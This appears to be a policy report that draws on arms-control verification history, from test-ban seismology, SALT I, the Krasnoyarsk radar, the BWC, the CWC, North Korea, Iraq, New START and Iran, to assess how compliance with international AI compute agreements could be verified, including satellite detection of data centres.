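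Western governments wanted to send inspectors to the sites of tremors that might have been underground nuclear tests. By early 1963 the Soviet Union had offered two or three inspections a year, and the United States had lowered its demand from at least eight to seven. Moscow regarded inspections as a cover for espionage, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 therefore left out underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, where each state could check with its own equipment. The American equipment included the Vela satellites, built to detect the flash of an explosion in the atmosphere or in space. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* calls them, in effect, the first satellites used to verify a treaty.

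Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no clear violation of any of the test-ban treaties. The one famous possible violation dates from September 1979, when a Vela satellite recorded a double flash over the southern ocean that looked like a small nuclear explosion. A White House panel thought it probably wasn't one, many later analysts have disagreed, and no state has admitted to a test. A faint signal can remain unexplained for decades even when the sensor works well on large explosions.

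The treaty reduced fallout but did not stop weapons development. The United States and the Soviet Union went on to explode more than a thousand devices underground, where the ban did not apply.

### Missile launchers and the promise not to hide them

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of strategic missiles. They agreed on a similar idea in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites. America's first successful photographic satellite, part of the CORONA programme, had flown in 1960. By 1968, according to The Space Review, American analysts were prepared to declare that the Soviet Union had begun no new intercontinental missile complexes in the past year, because they were confident that CORONA would have photographed any.

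The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT I, produced two agreements in May 1972. The first, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972), barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles and capped launch tubes on submarines at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union. The second, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against missiles. It originally allowed each country two defended areas with at most 100 launchers in each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. A later protocol reduced this to one area.

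The SALT I negotiators counted launchers because satellites could photograph them. A silo is large, takes a long time to dig, and has roads and fences around it. The warheads are hidden from satellites inside the nose of the missile. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* explains that the agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides could enlarge their forces by putting several on each missile.

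American officials had considered a ban on testing such multiple warheads. According to The Space Review, Colonel Lew Allen of the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the American reconnaissance satellites, explained in 1969 why it would be hard to verify. The satellites dropped their exposed film back to Earth in capsules. A satellite releasing capsules and a missile releasing warheads both put several objects into space, and Allen found that the two could not be reliably told apart by weight, drag, propulsion or release timing. A ban broad enough to cover the warheads could also have covered the American satellites.

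In both agreements, each side promised to use its own national technical means in a manner consistent with international law, not to interfere with the other side's means, and not to impede them through deliberate concealment. The promise about concealment did not require changes to "current construction, assembly, conversion, or overhaul practices". The phrase "national technical means" also let both governments protect their satellites without publicly admitting that they had any.

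The promises worked fairly well, though they needed constant attention. A State Department report of July 1979, printed in the record of a U.S. Senate hearing, describes a substantial increase in Soviet concealment in 1974. The concealment did not prevent verification, but the Americans complained because they feared that it would if it kept growing. By early 1975 they concluded that it had stopped growing. The Senate Intelligence Committee still expected the Soviet Union to continue nearly all its existing concealment under the next treaty, SALT II.

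Photographs also raised false alarms. In 1973 the United States noticed extra silos of a new design, which would have broken the agreement if they were for missiles. The Soviet Union replied that they were launch-control centres, and further intelligence supported this. But without the right to inspect the silos on site, the United States did not close the matter until early 1977, almost four years later.

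Other disputes were about definitions. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the two sides never agreed on a definition of "heavy". The United States announced its own on the last day of the talks. The Soviet delegation rejected it and later deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced, without violating the text. Better cameras would not have settled this dispute. According to *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics*, a report that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance gave the Senate concluded that Moscow had exploited the loopholes but committed no clear-cut violation. The undefined capability thresholds in the Finnish-Norwegian Call would invite similar disputes if it became binding in that form.

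Outside monitoring can favor a closed country over an open one, because the open country is easier to observe. At the 1979 U.S. Senate hearing, a senator asked how the Soviet Union could know that 177 abandoned American missile launchers, some of them sold to private owners, were out of use. Sidney Graybeal, who had represented the United States in the Standing Consultative Commission, the joint body for complaints, answered that the Soviets had satellites and could also look up the sales in county records or drive out to see the launchers. Americans could not do the same in Siberia.

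### Estimating the size of an underground explosion

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to a yield of 150 kilotons, the energy released by 150,000 tonnes of TNT. By then both sides could easily detect explosions of this size from abroad, but measuring their yield was difficult.

Seismologists estimate yield from the body-wave magnitude, m, a logarithmic measure of the short waves that travel through the Earth's interior. For explosions at one test site, magnitude rises with yield roughly as

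m = a + b log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons, b is about 0.75 to 0.8, and a depends on the rock. Commonly used values are a = 3.92 and b = 0.81 for the American site in Nevada, and a = 4.45 and b = 0.75 for the main Soviet site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The hot rock deep below Nevada absorbs more of the waves, so the same explosion registers as a weaker event there.

| True yield (kilotons) | Magnitude in Nevada | Magnitude at Semipalatinsk | Yield that the Nevada formula would give for the Soviet test |
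|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.73 | 5.20 | 38 |
| 50 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 169 |
| 150 | 5.68 | 6.08 | 467 |

American scientists knew the yields of their own tests but not those of Soviet ones. If they had applied the Nevada formula to tests in Kazakhstan without correction, a legal test of 50 kilotons would have looked like a violation. They made a correction but argued for years about its size.

The estimates also had random error. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, an error of 0.1 changes the estimated yield by about 36 per cent at Semipalatinsk, and an error of 0.2 by about 85 per cent. The American government long described its estimates as uncertain by a factor of two, so an estimate of 150 kilotons meant the true yield was very probably between 75 and 300. Averaging over many stations and tests reduces random error, but it does not correct a wrong value of a, which shifts every estimate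 in the same direction.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations of the 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests. Many seismologists thought the same tests were consistent with the limit once they allowed for the geology. Both sides had agreed in 1974 to exchange geological data and the yields of some past tests for calibration, but only when they ratified the treaty, and the United States was unwilling to ratify a treaty it considered hard to verify. They broke this deadlock in 1988, when each measured an explosion at the other's test site with instruments on the spot. The treaty entered into force in 1990 with a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of larger tests. Outside monitoring could probably have supported the limit much earlier, but it first needed a small amount of access for calibration.

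### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty also restricted radars. A nationwide missile defence would need large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can track many warheads at once. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, explain that interceptors and launchers could be stockpiled in secret and deployed fairly quickly, but a Soviet radar of this kind took five to seven years to build and could not be hidden from satellites. Construction of the radars would therefore give early warning of a forbidden defence.

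Both countries also needed such radars to warn them of an attack. The treaty allowed new warning radars only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". A radar on the coast that faces the sea can detect incoming missiles but is of limited use in defending the interior. Each country could therefore use satellite photographs to check where the other's radars were and which way they faced, instead of having to judge their purpose.

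In July 1983 American intelligence found a large phased-array radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Its receiver building eventually stood about 80 metres high and 150 metres long. Even so, analysts thought construction had begun in 1981 or 1982, so satellites had probably missed it for a year or more. Koch and colleagues suggest that nobody had a reason to give that region high priority.

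Moscow said that the radar was for tracking objects in space. The treaty allowed large phased-array radars for that purpose, according to a State Department analysis. American negotiators had first sought the right to approve such exceptions, then at least advance notice of them, and the Soviet side had refused both. But the radar's site and orientation were poorly suited to space tracking, and even critics of the Reagan administration found the explanation unconvincing.

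American officials continued to disagree about what the radar was for. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main mission was detecting and tracking missiles and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. Some in the Defense Department believed it could direct interceptors in battle, but members of Congress who visited the site in 1987 thought it poorly suited to that role. Former Soviet officials have since said it was a warning radar, and that they had avoided a legal site in the far north because building on permafrost would be difficult and expensive. The Verifier did not have to settle this disagreement, because a warning radar in that location was also illegal.

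At first the Soviet Union rejected the American charge. From October 1985 it offered partial solutions, including a halt to construction if the United States stopped work on its radars in Greenland and Britain. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar unconditionally, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called the radar a clear violation. Monitoring had detected the violation, though slightly late, but had not deterred it. Soviet officials reportedly knew that the site broke the treaty but expected the Americans to treat the breach as a technicality.

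### A sensor network without a treaty in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban every nuclear explosion, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Baker counted eight that had not, and Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The treaty's preparatory organisation in Vienna has still built the monitoring network, with about 300 stations around the world that detect waves in the ground, the oceans and the air, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive material.

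A state gains little protection by refusing to host a station, because seismic waves cross its borders and reach stations in countries that agreed to host them. North Korea has not signed the treaty, yet the network recorded all six of its declared tests between 2006 and 2017. Seismic waves can show that an explosion took place, but radioactive material is the most direct evidence that it was nuclear. A station in Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test, which was smaller than a kiloton, but the network found none after the 2009 test.

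North Korea announced its tests, so its case is less informative about a state that tries to hide them. Such a state could set off a small device in a large underground cavity, which in favourable conditions can weaken the seismic signal by a factor of about 70. The treaty provides for on-site inspections of suspicious events, but only once it is in force. Until then, the network can supply data about a suspicious tremor, but nobody has the right to inspect the site.

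Baker reports that this network has had no known major failure, and neither have the strongest systems for monitoring the spread of nuclear weapons and for monitoring American and Russian arsenals, both of which use inspections. However, an undiscovered violation would not appear in the record.

### How well the same conditions fit AI

All these agreements relied on something large or loud that a state needed for the forbidden activity and could not easily disguise. The rough equivalent for frontier AI is the data centre, with its buildings, power supply and cooling. A treaty could, for example, ban new data centres above 100 megawatts. That would be much like the SALT I rule on silos, and a Verifier would need only to find the sites and estimate their size.

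Unlike data centres, missile silos have no civilian use. Freezing their number harmed neither side's economy, whereas a ban on large data centres would also restrict ordinary business and science. Governments will probably prefer to regulate what data centres do, but this is hard to check from outside because a data centre's exterior reveals little about the computation inside. The air limits of the 1920s failed because of the same problem.

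A 100-megawatt site filled with H100s could perform 10^26 operations in about a month, but an outside verifier would know little about whether it had. Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests had better evidence because the explosion itself produced the waves they measured, so they could detect a test rather than just the existence of a test site.

The closest precedent for a rule about how hardware is used is a dispute over an air-defence radar. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defence equipment against strategic missiles. In 1973 and 1974, according to the State Department report in the U.S. Senate record, the United States observed what appeared to be a radar of the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system tracking missiles in flight. The radar was legal, and only its use was in question. Moscow denied any violation, but the activity stopped shortly after the United States complained. The United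 States could monitor use because a working radar transmits and other sensors can detect the missile it tracks. A data centre does not need to transmit a comparable signal of what it is computing. Its power consumption may vary in ways that suggest training, but its owner can smooth out the variation or run other work at the same time.

Baker argues that, with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties would be no harder than what states managed for nuclear weapons. The argument depends on mechanisms built into chips and on inspections to confirm that nobody has tampered with them, so it gives little reason to think compliance could be verified in a state that refuses both.

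Even an estimate of capacity would have a systematic error like the one at Semipalatinsk. If the Prover's chips perform twice as many operations per unit of energy as the Verifier assumes, the estimate for every site will be half the true figure. More satellite passes would not correct this, but the remedy used in 1988 might. The Verifier could calibrate its estimates for the whole country by visiting one representative data centre or testing a few chips of known origin. Either would require some access, but far less than a right to inspect every site.

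A promise not to interfere with satellites should be easy to carry over to an AI agreement, since the major AI powers all operate satellites and want to protect them. However, it would protect the less informative sources. The best outside evidence about computation would probably come from intercepted communications, hacking or people inside the project, and no government is likely to promise to leave foreign hackers and spies alone.

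The clause on concealment is more troublesome. In 1972 it exempted existing practices, which did limited harm because both sides already built silos and tested missiles where satellites could observe them. Computing already takes place indoors, on encrypted networks, behind strict commercial security. An AI agreement with the same exemption could stop a state from burying a new data centre or disguising its cooling equipment, but the computation would remain as hidden as it is now. Removing the exemption would force companies to give up security measures they need against thieves.

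Detecting violations in time is also difficult. Analysts found the Krasnoyarsk radar a year or more after work began, and still had a few years before it could operate. Data centres can be built faster. In 2024 the company xAI said it had installed 100,000 chips in a former factory in Memphis in 122 days. Changing what an existing cluster computes takes far less time. In Gan's illustrative model, the response window at the start of a pause is 12 months, so a detection delay like the one at Krasnoyarsk could use up all of it.

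Finally, each partial limit left rivals free to compete in whatever it did not cover. After 1963 they tested underground, and after 1972 they put more warheads on each missile. A limit on large data centres would similarly encourage a state to spread training over many small sites or look for more efficient algorithms. The Admiralty could tolerate a few thousand hidden tons because they would not decide a war. Outside checks on an AI limit must likewise catch any violation large enough to matter, but better algorithms steadily reduce the computing such a violation requires.

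## When inspections were absent, blocked or ended

Germ weapons are much harder to observe from abroad than battleships or missile silos. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and it fits inside an ordinary building. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons but gives no one the right to inspect. It has 189 parties but no organisation to carry it out, only a support office of four people, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). A government that suspects another can ask for consultations or request an investigation by the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

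### The programme that the convention missed

The Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian medical organisation. Biopreparat and the military institutes together employed tens of thousands of people.

Western governments had satellite photographs of some sites, but the buildings could have been civilian or military. Their best lead was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, questioned Soviet doctors in the 1980s and considered the meat explanation plausible. He could not work in the city until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was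 responsible. Meselson's team then mapped where the victims had been on one day in April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team published its result 15 years after the outbreak.

By the mid-1980s the United States was publicly, and correctly, accusing the Soviet Union of keeping an offensive biological weapons programme. It had also accused Moscow of supplying toxins for attacks in South-East Asia, citing a "yellow rain" that Meselson and others later identified as bee droppings. Most specialists now doubt that second accusation. Other governments had little way to tell which accusation had better evidence behind it.

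The scale of the programme became clear only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. American intelligence had suspected a programme for years without knowing how large it was. By then it had run in secret for about 15 years, despite the convention's ban. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, count this as a failure of the convention, because its members had relied on self-reporting and learned the truth from defectors.

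### Yearly returns and the talks on verification

In the 1990s the BWC's members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that the visits would not catch a determined cheater but would expose biodefence work and the trade secrets that its drug companies had lobbied to protect. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the objection ended the talks.

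Only a confidence-building measure remains, a voluntary or lightly binding exchange of information that reduces suspicion without proving compliance. Every party is supposed to file a report about the previous year by 15 April. The report covers laboratories and biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, publications, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants.

Participation has improved. Members filed 106 returns in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024, or about three in five members, according to CBW Events (2025), a reporting service on the BWC talks. By 12 September 2025 they had filed 108 for that year. In an August 2025 briefing transcribed in the United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the head of the support unit said that the number of members that had never filed had fallen from 62 in 2020 to 35, and that 63 had filed in each of the past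 six years.

Far fewer governments use the returns. About 65 per cent of those filed in 2025 were closed to the public, although every member state could read them. At a workshop in late 2024, the unit asked officials responsible for their countries' returns whether they read other countries' returns. Of the roughly 60 who answered, 7 per cent read them regularly, 34 per cent sometimes, 30 per cent hardly ever and 29 per cent never. In *BWC confidence building measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues also complain of a lack of analysis and question whether the returns are accurate and complete.

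In the late 1980s the Soviet Union filed returns that left out its offensive programme, and nobody could have detected the omission from the returns alone. A return becomes useful when someone can compare it with another source, such as a defector's list of institutes, and ask the government to explain any false figure it filed. The unit's head called the returns "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

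Members reopened the subject of verification in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes broad support for the group's draft report, with objections mainly from Iran and Russia. The United States has also questioned references to legally binding measures. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, at least informally, by the end of the August 2026 session. The text remains provisional until they adopt the whole report by consensus. Their last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the Italian ambassador Leonardo Bencini has warned that the process risks "imploding" if it fails.

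Adopting the draft report would create another working group on verification but would not bring in inspectors. In August, the delegates were still debating which topics the new group could discuss. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on the transfer of materials and technology among the most contested points, so the report could also fail over an issue unrelated to verification.

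Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, argues that biological weapons spread less widely than many people feared, and he credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in this. He may be right, but many governments also found germ weapons unreliable and had other reasons to leave them alone. Without verification, it is hard to know how many members needed the treaty to restrain them.

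### A right to inspect that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a much stronger rule. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspection, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The procedure is quick by diplomatic standards:

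1. The accuser sends the OPCW the location and the reason for its suspicion.
2. The organisation's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
3. The accused state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and must bring it to the edge of the site within 36 hours of landing.
4. It must let the team inside within 108 hours of landing. It may cover sensitive equipment, switch off computers and negotiate which rooms the inspectors enter, provided that it makes every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion in some other way.

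No government is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although several have accused others of breaking the convention. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site, and could expect a demand for an inspection in return. The inspection could also wrongly clear a guilty state, because four or five days can pass before inspectors get access, which is enough time to empty a small laboratory. The accused would then present the inspectors' failure to find anything as proof of innocence.

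A state may be violating a treaty even if no one has requested an inspection. Syria used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and investigators established this through other procedures, including interviews and samples from the attack sites. Wasil and colleagues note that members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights.

If the 108 hours applied to AI, inspectors could still count the chips in a large data centre, because a government could not empty it in that time. But the government's engineers could delete a forbidden model or move it elsewhere in minutes.

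### North Korea's plutonium declaration

North Korea let inspectors in and then refused them access to two sites. It had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1985, which obliged it to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. Its first declaration, in May 1992, listed about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb. North Korea said it had separated the plutonium in a single experiment in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon.

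Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the Yongbyon reprocessing plant with cloth and sent the dust to laboratories abroad. Reactor plutonium contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the clock starts again at zero. If the small decay of the americium itself is ignored, the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 after t years is

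r = e^(λt) − 1, where λ = ln 2 / 14.3 ≈ 0.0485 per year

| When the plant separated the plutonium | Approximate age in mid-1992 (years) | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1989 | 3.0 | 0.16 |
| March 1990 | 2.3 | 0.12 |
| Mid-1991 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

A single experiment should have left dust of one age, but the laboratories found several ages, which pointed to separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium that North Korea presented also did not match the waste it said came from the same experiment. So the declaration was wrong, but the laboratories could not tell from the dust how much plutonium was missing, because a few particles have the same ratio whether they come from a gram or a kilogram.

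Inspectors might have been able to answer that question by examining the waste. American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like waste stores, one of which North Korea had apparently tried to hide under earth and trees. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear work.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asked for a special inspection of both sites. The agency can request such a visit, outside its routine inspections, when the information a state provides is not enough for the agency to do its job. The agency's Board of Governors, made up of member states, saw the photographs and backed the request. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the Board found it in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement and referred the case to the Security Council. In May the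 Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

The IAEA Board found that North Korea had failed to meet its obligations and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The evidence clearly supported both findings. The Board did not find that North Korea had a bomb or a hidden stock of plutonium. American intelligence judged that it probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but that estimate remains unproven. In 1994 North Korea unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had been operated. It tested a nuclear device in 2006, but by then it had separated far more plutonium, so the test does not show what it had in 1992.

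### Iraq's missing weapons

Inspectors in Iraq made almost the opposite mistakes before and after 1991. Until the Gulf War, the IAEA visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared and missed a large weapons programme elsewhere. Baker describes how Iraq came close to building a bomb despite these inspections, which led governments to strengthen the system considerably.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up all its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq delayed inspectors, moved equipment and once fired warning shots while inspectors were photographing a convoy. Until 1995, it denied having had an offensive biological weapons programme. But in the summer of 1991 it had secretly destroyed most of its remaining banned weapons, with no inspectors present and poor records. Iraq had largely obeyed the order to disarm,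 but it had broken the disclosure rules and destroyed the evidence that would have shown it had disarmed.

Inspectors tried to account for Iraq's weapons by adding up what it had made or imported, subtracting what it had used or destroyed, and asking about the rest. In January 2003 Blix, who by then led the UN inspectors in Iraq, described an air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had declared. The difference could have reflected a hidden arsenal or poor wartime records. Blix warned against assuming that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but he did not rule it out.

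The American and British governments concluded that Iraq still had banned weapons, because it had lied before, it was still evasive, and analysts could think of no good reason for a disarmed country to endure sanctions when it could prove it had disarmed. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies declared that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors returned that November and carried out about 700 inspections without finding stockpiles, but many officials took this as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding them, reasoning by which no inspection result could have counted in Iraq's favour.

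After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team with access to the sites, documents and prisoners, found no stockpiles. It concluded that Saddam Hussein had wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to believe that he might still have the weapons. He also had reason to keep inspectors away from his offices and guards, because American intelligence had used the inspections in the 1990s to spy on his security services. The trade-off between transparency and security was therefore real, and Iraq's obstruction was poor evidence of what weapons it had.

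### New START after the inspectors left

Inspections under New START, the last nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, ended while both countries still promised to stay within its limits. The treaty, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspectors could count the warheads on a selected missile, which satellites could not do.

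Sources differ on when New START inspections ended because they ended in stages. The United States and Russia paused them in 2020 because of COVID-19, and they never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). Russia refused to restart them in August 2022. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of non-compliance, and in February President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required data exchanges, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, but pledged to respect the treaty's caps.

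The United States still had a good baseline. In the last exchange, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads deployed on 540 missiles and bombers, one warhead below the limit. The United States also continued to watch the bases by satellite. In its report for 2024, the State Department said it could not determine that Russia had stayed under the warhead limit throughout the year. It said Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number at times, but it was confident that there had been no large-scale violation.

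That conclusion was useful even without access, because a few extra warheads would have made little military difference. Russia had plainly broken the rules on inspections and data, so President Donald Trump had some grounds for saying it was "grossly" violating the treaty, but the public evidence did not show that it had grossly violated the caps.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Washington did not take up the offer. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which ended in August. In late September the Kremlin complained that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (*Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). There was still no new framework on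 20 October, when the Kremlin's spokesman called the situation extremely dangerous. Trump had just said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in November (An ninh Thủ đô, *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí*, 2026). Since the treaty expired there has been no binding cap, so a count of Russian warheads now provides intelligence about a rival but cannot verify compliance.

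The baseline remained useful for years because missiles, submarines and silos change slowly. A baseline for AI chips would go out of date faster. If a country's computing power doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, then three years after the last inspection it would have 64 times the computing power that inspectors had confirmed.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran is still a party to the NPT and obliged to admit inspectors. In 2002 an exiled opposition group first brought Iran's hidden facilities to wide attention. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran then gradually abandoned the limits and reduced inspectors' access.

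In *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), the Iranian news site Tabnak published what it describes as the IAEA's latest report, which includes a chronology. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material and activities at undeclared places. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety at the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement.

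Inspectors returned to some undamaged sites. In September 2025 the two sides signed an agreement in Cairo on procedures for inspecting the rest, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, the day the Board passed another resolution demanding information. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with more attacks on nuclear sites. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

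| | Last known before the strikes | Position in the autumn of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched to 60 per cent | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025 | Amount and whereabouts unverified |
| Declared nuclear sites | Inspectors had access | Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, and nothing else |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, a day before a planned visit | Never inspected; exact location unconfirmed |
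| Bombed sites | Working or under construction | No sign of attempts to repair them |

The uranium matters most. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's measure, according to Radio Farda's *آژانس*. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that satellites have recorded vehicles moving near the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran stored such material. The images do not show what the vehicles were carrying. The uranium containers are small enough to move by road, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence that they are still in the tunnels.

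In its report of 13 November 2026 on Iran, the IAEA stated that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The agency did not find that Iran had taken uranium for a weapon, but it could no longer give the assurance that inspections are meant to provide. Its Board reached much the same position on North Korea in 1993, though in that case it also had laboratory results that contradicted the country's declaration.

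Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*). The refusal could be a cover for moving uranium to a secret plant, or it could be a genuine wartime precaution, since an inspector's report on which stocks survived would help an enemy choose its next targets. Iran's enrichment before the war, which went far beyond the needs of its power plants, is a better reason for concern than the refusal.

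### When a refusal is evidence

A refusal is evidence of a violation to the extent that a compliant state in the same position would have agreed. If North Korea's suspected waste stores had been ordinary military buildings, it could have shown them to inspectors without giving up much and ended a dangerous crisis. Instead, it announced that it would leave the NPT. Iraq in 2002 had no comparable way to end its crisis. It could open every building, and eventually opened most of the ones inspectors asked for, but it could not produce weapons it had already destroyed or records it had never kept.

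North Korea's refusal also came after physical evidence had raised a narrow question that the visit could have answered. Suspicion of Iraq rested much more on gaps in its accounts and its history of lying. Iraq obstructed inspections at so many sites over so many years that the obstruction gave no reason to suspect one site over another. Analysts then counted the same evasiveness three times, as a reason to suspect hidden weapons, a reason to trust weak informants and an explanation for why inspectors found nothing.

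Refusing inspections is even weaker evidence of cheating in wartime. Russia and Iran both closed their sites during armed conflict with the inspecting power or its allies, and would have had reasons to do so whether or not they were cheating. The State Department and the IAEA sensibly reported what they could no longer confirm. The remaining uncertainty was tolerable in Russia's case because a small excess mattered little, but it is not in Iran's, where one lost consignment could be enough for several bombs.

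The Soviet case shows that a state can violate a treaty without ever refusing an inspection. The BWC has no provision for inspections, so its members never have to refuse one, whether or not they comply. The same will be true of a government that signs an AI norm with no provision for access. The lack of a refusal should leave a committee about as uncertain about that government's compliance as it was before.

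Suppose a state has declared 400,000 AI chips, but foreign sales records show deliveries of 450,000, many of them to one address. If the state, in peacetime, refuses a visit to that address and won't even let inspectors count the chips without touching the software, the committee would be in a position like the IAEA's in 1993. It could reasonably find that the declaration was unreliable and that the state had failed to resolve the discrepancy, but it could not conclude that anyone had used the missing chips for a forbidden training run.

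If the state instead answers that it scrapped 50,000 worn-out chips two years ago, the case resembles Iraq's, because the answer may be true but impossible to prove. An AI agreement could avoid some of these disputes by requiring states to report chips when they scrap them and keep the serial numbers or, better, to let a neutral witness watch the destruction. This would take little effort at the time and can't be done later.

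## Finding large data centres from outside a country

Tens of thousands of AI chips need a large building, a large power supply and cooling equipment. Much of this infrastructure is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it without the Prover's permission. A Verifier that doubts the Prover's declaration can therefore search for undeclared data centres, and its chances of finding one depend mostly on the size of the data centre.

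### Cooling units, generators and substations

The main hall of a data centre is a wide building with a flat or gently sloping roof, often white to reflect the sun. A warehouse can look the same from above, so analysts pay more attention to the equipment around the hall. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public survey of AI data centres, says in its *Methodology* that it looks for rectangular cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators along the walls, and a substation that takes power from the grid. A building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

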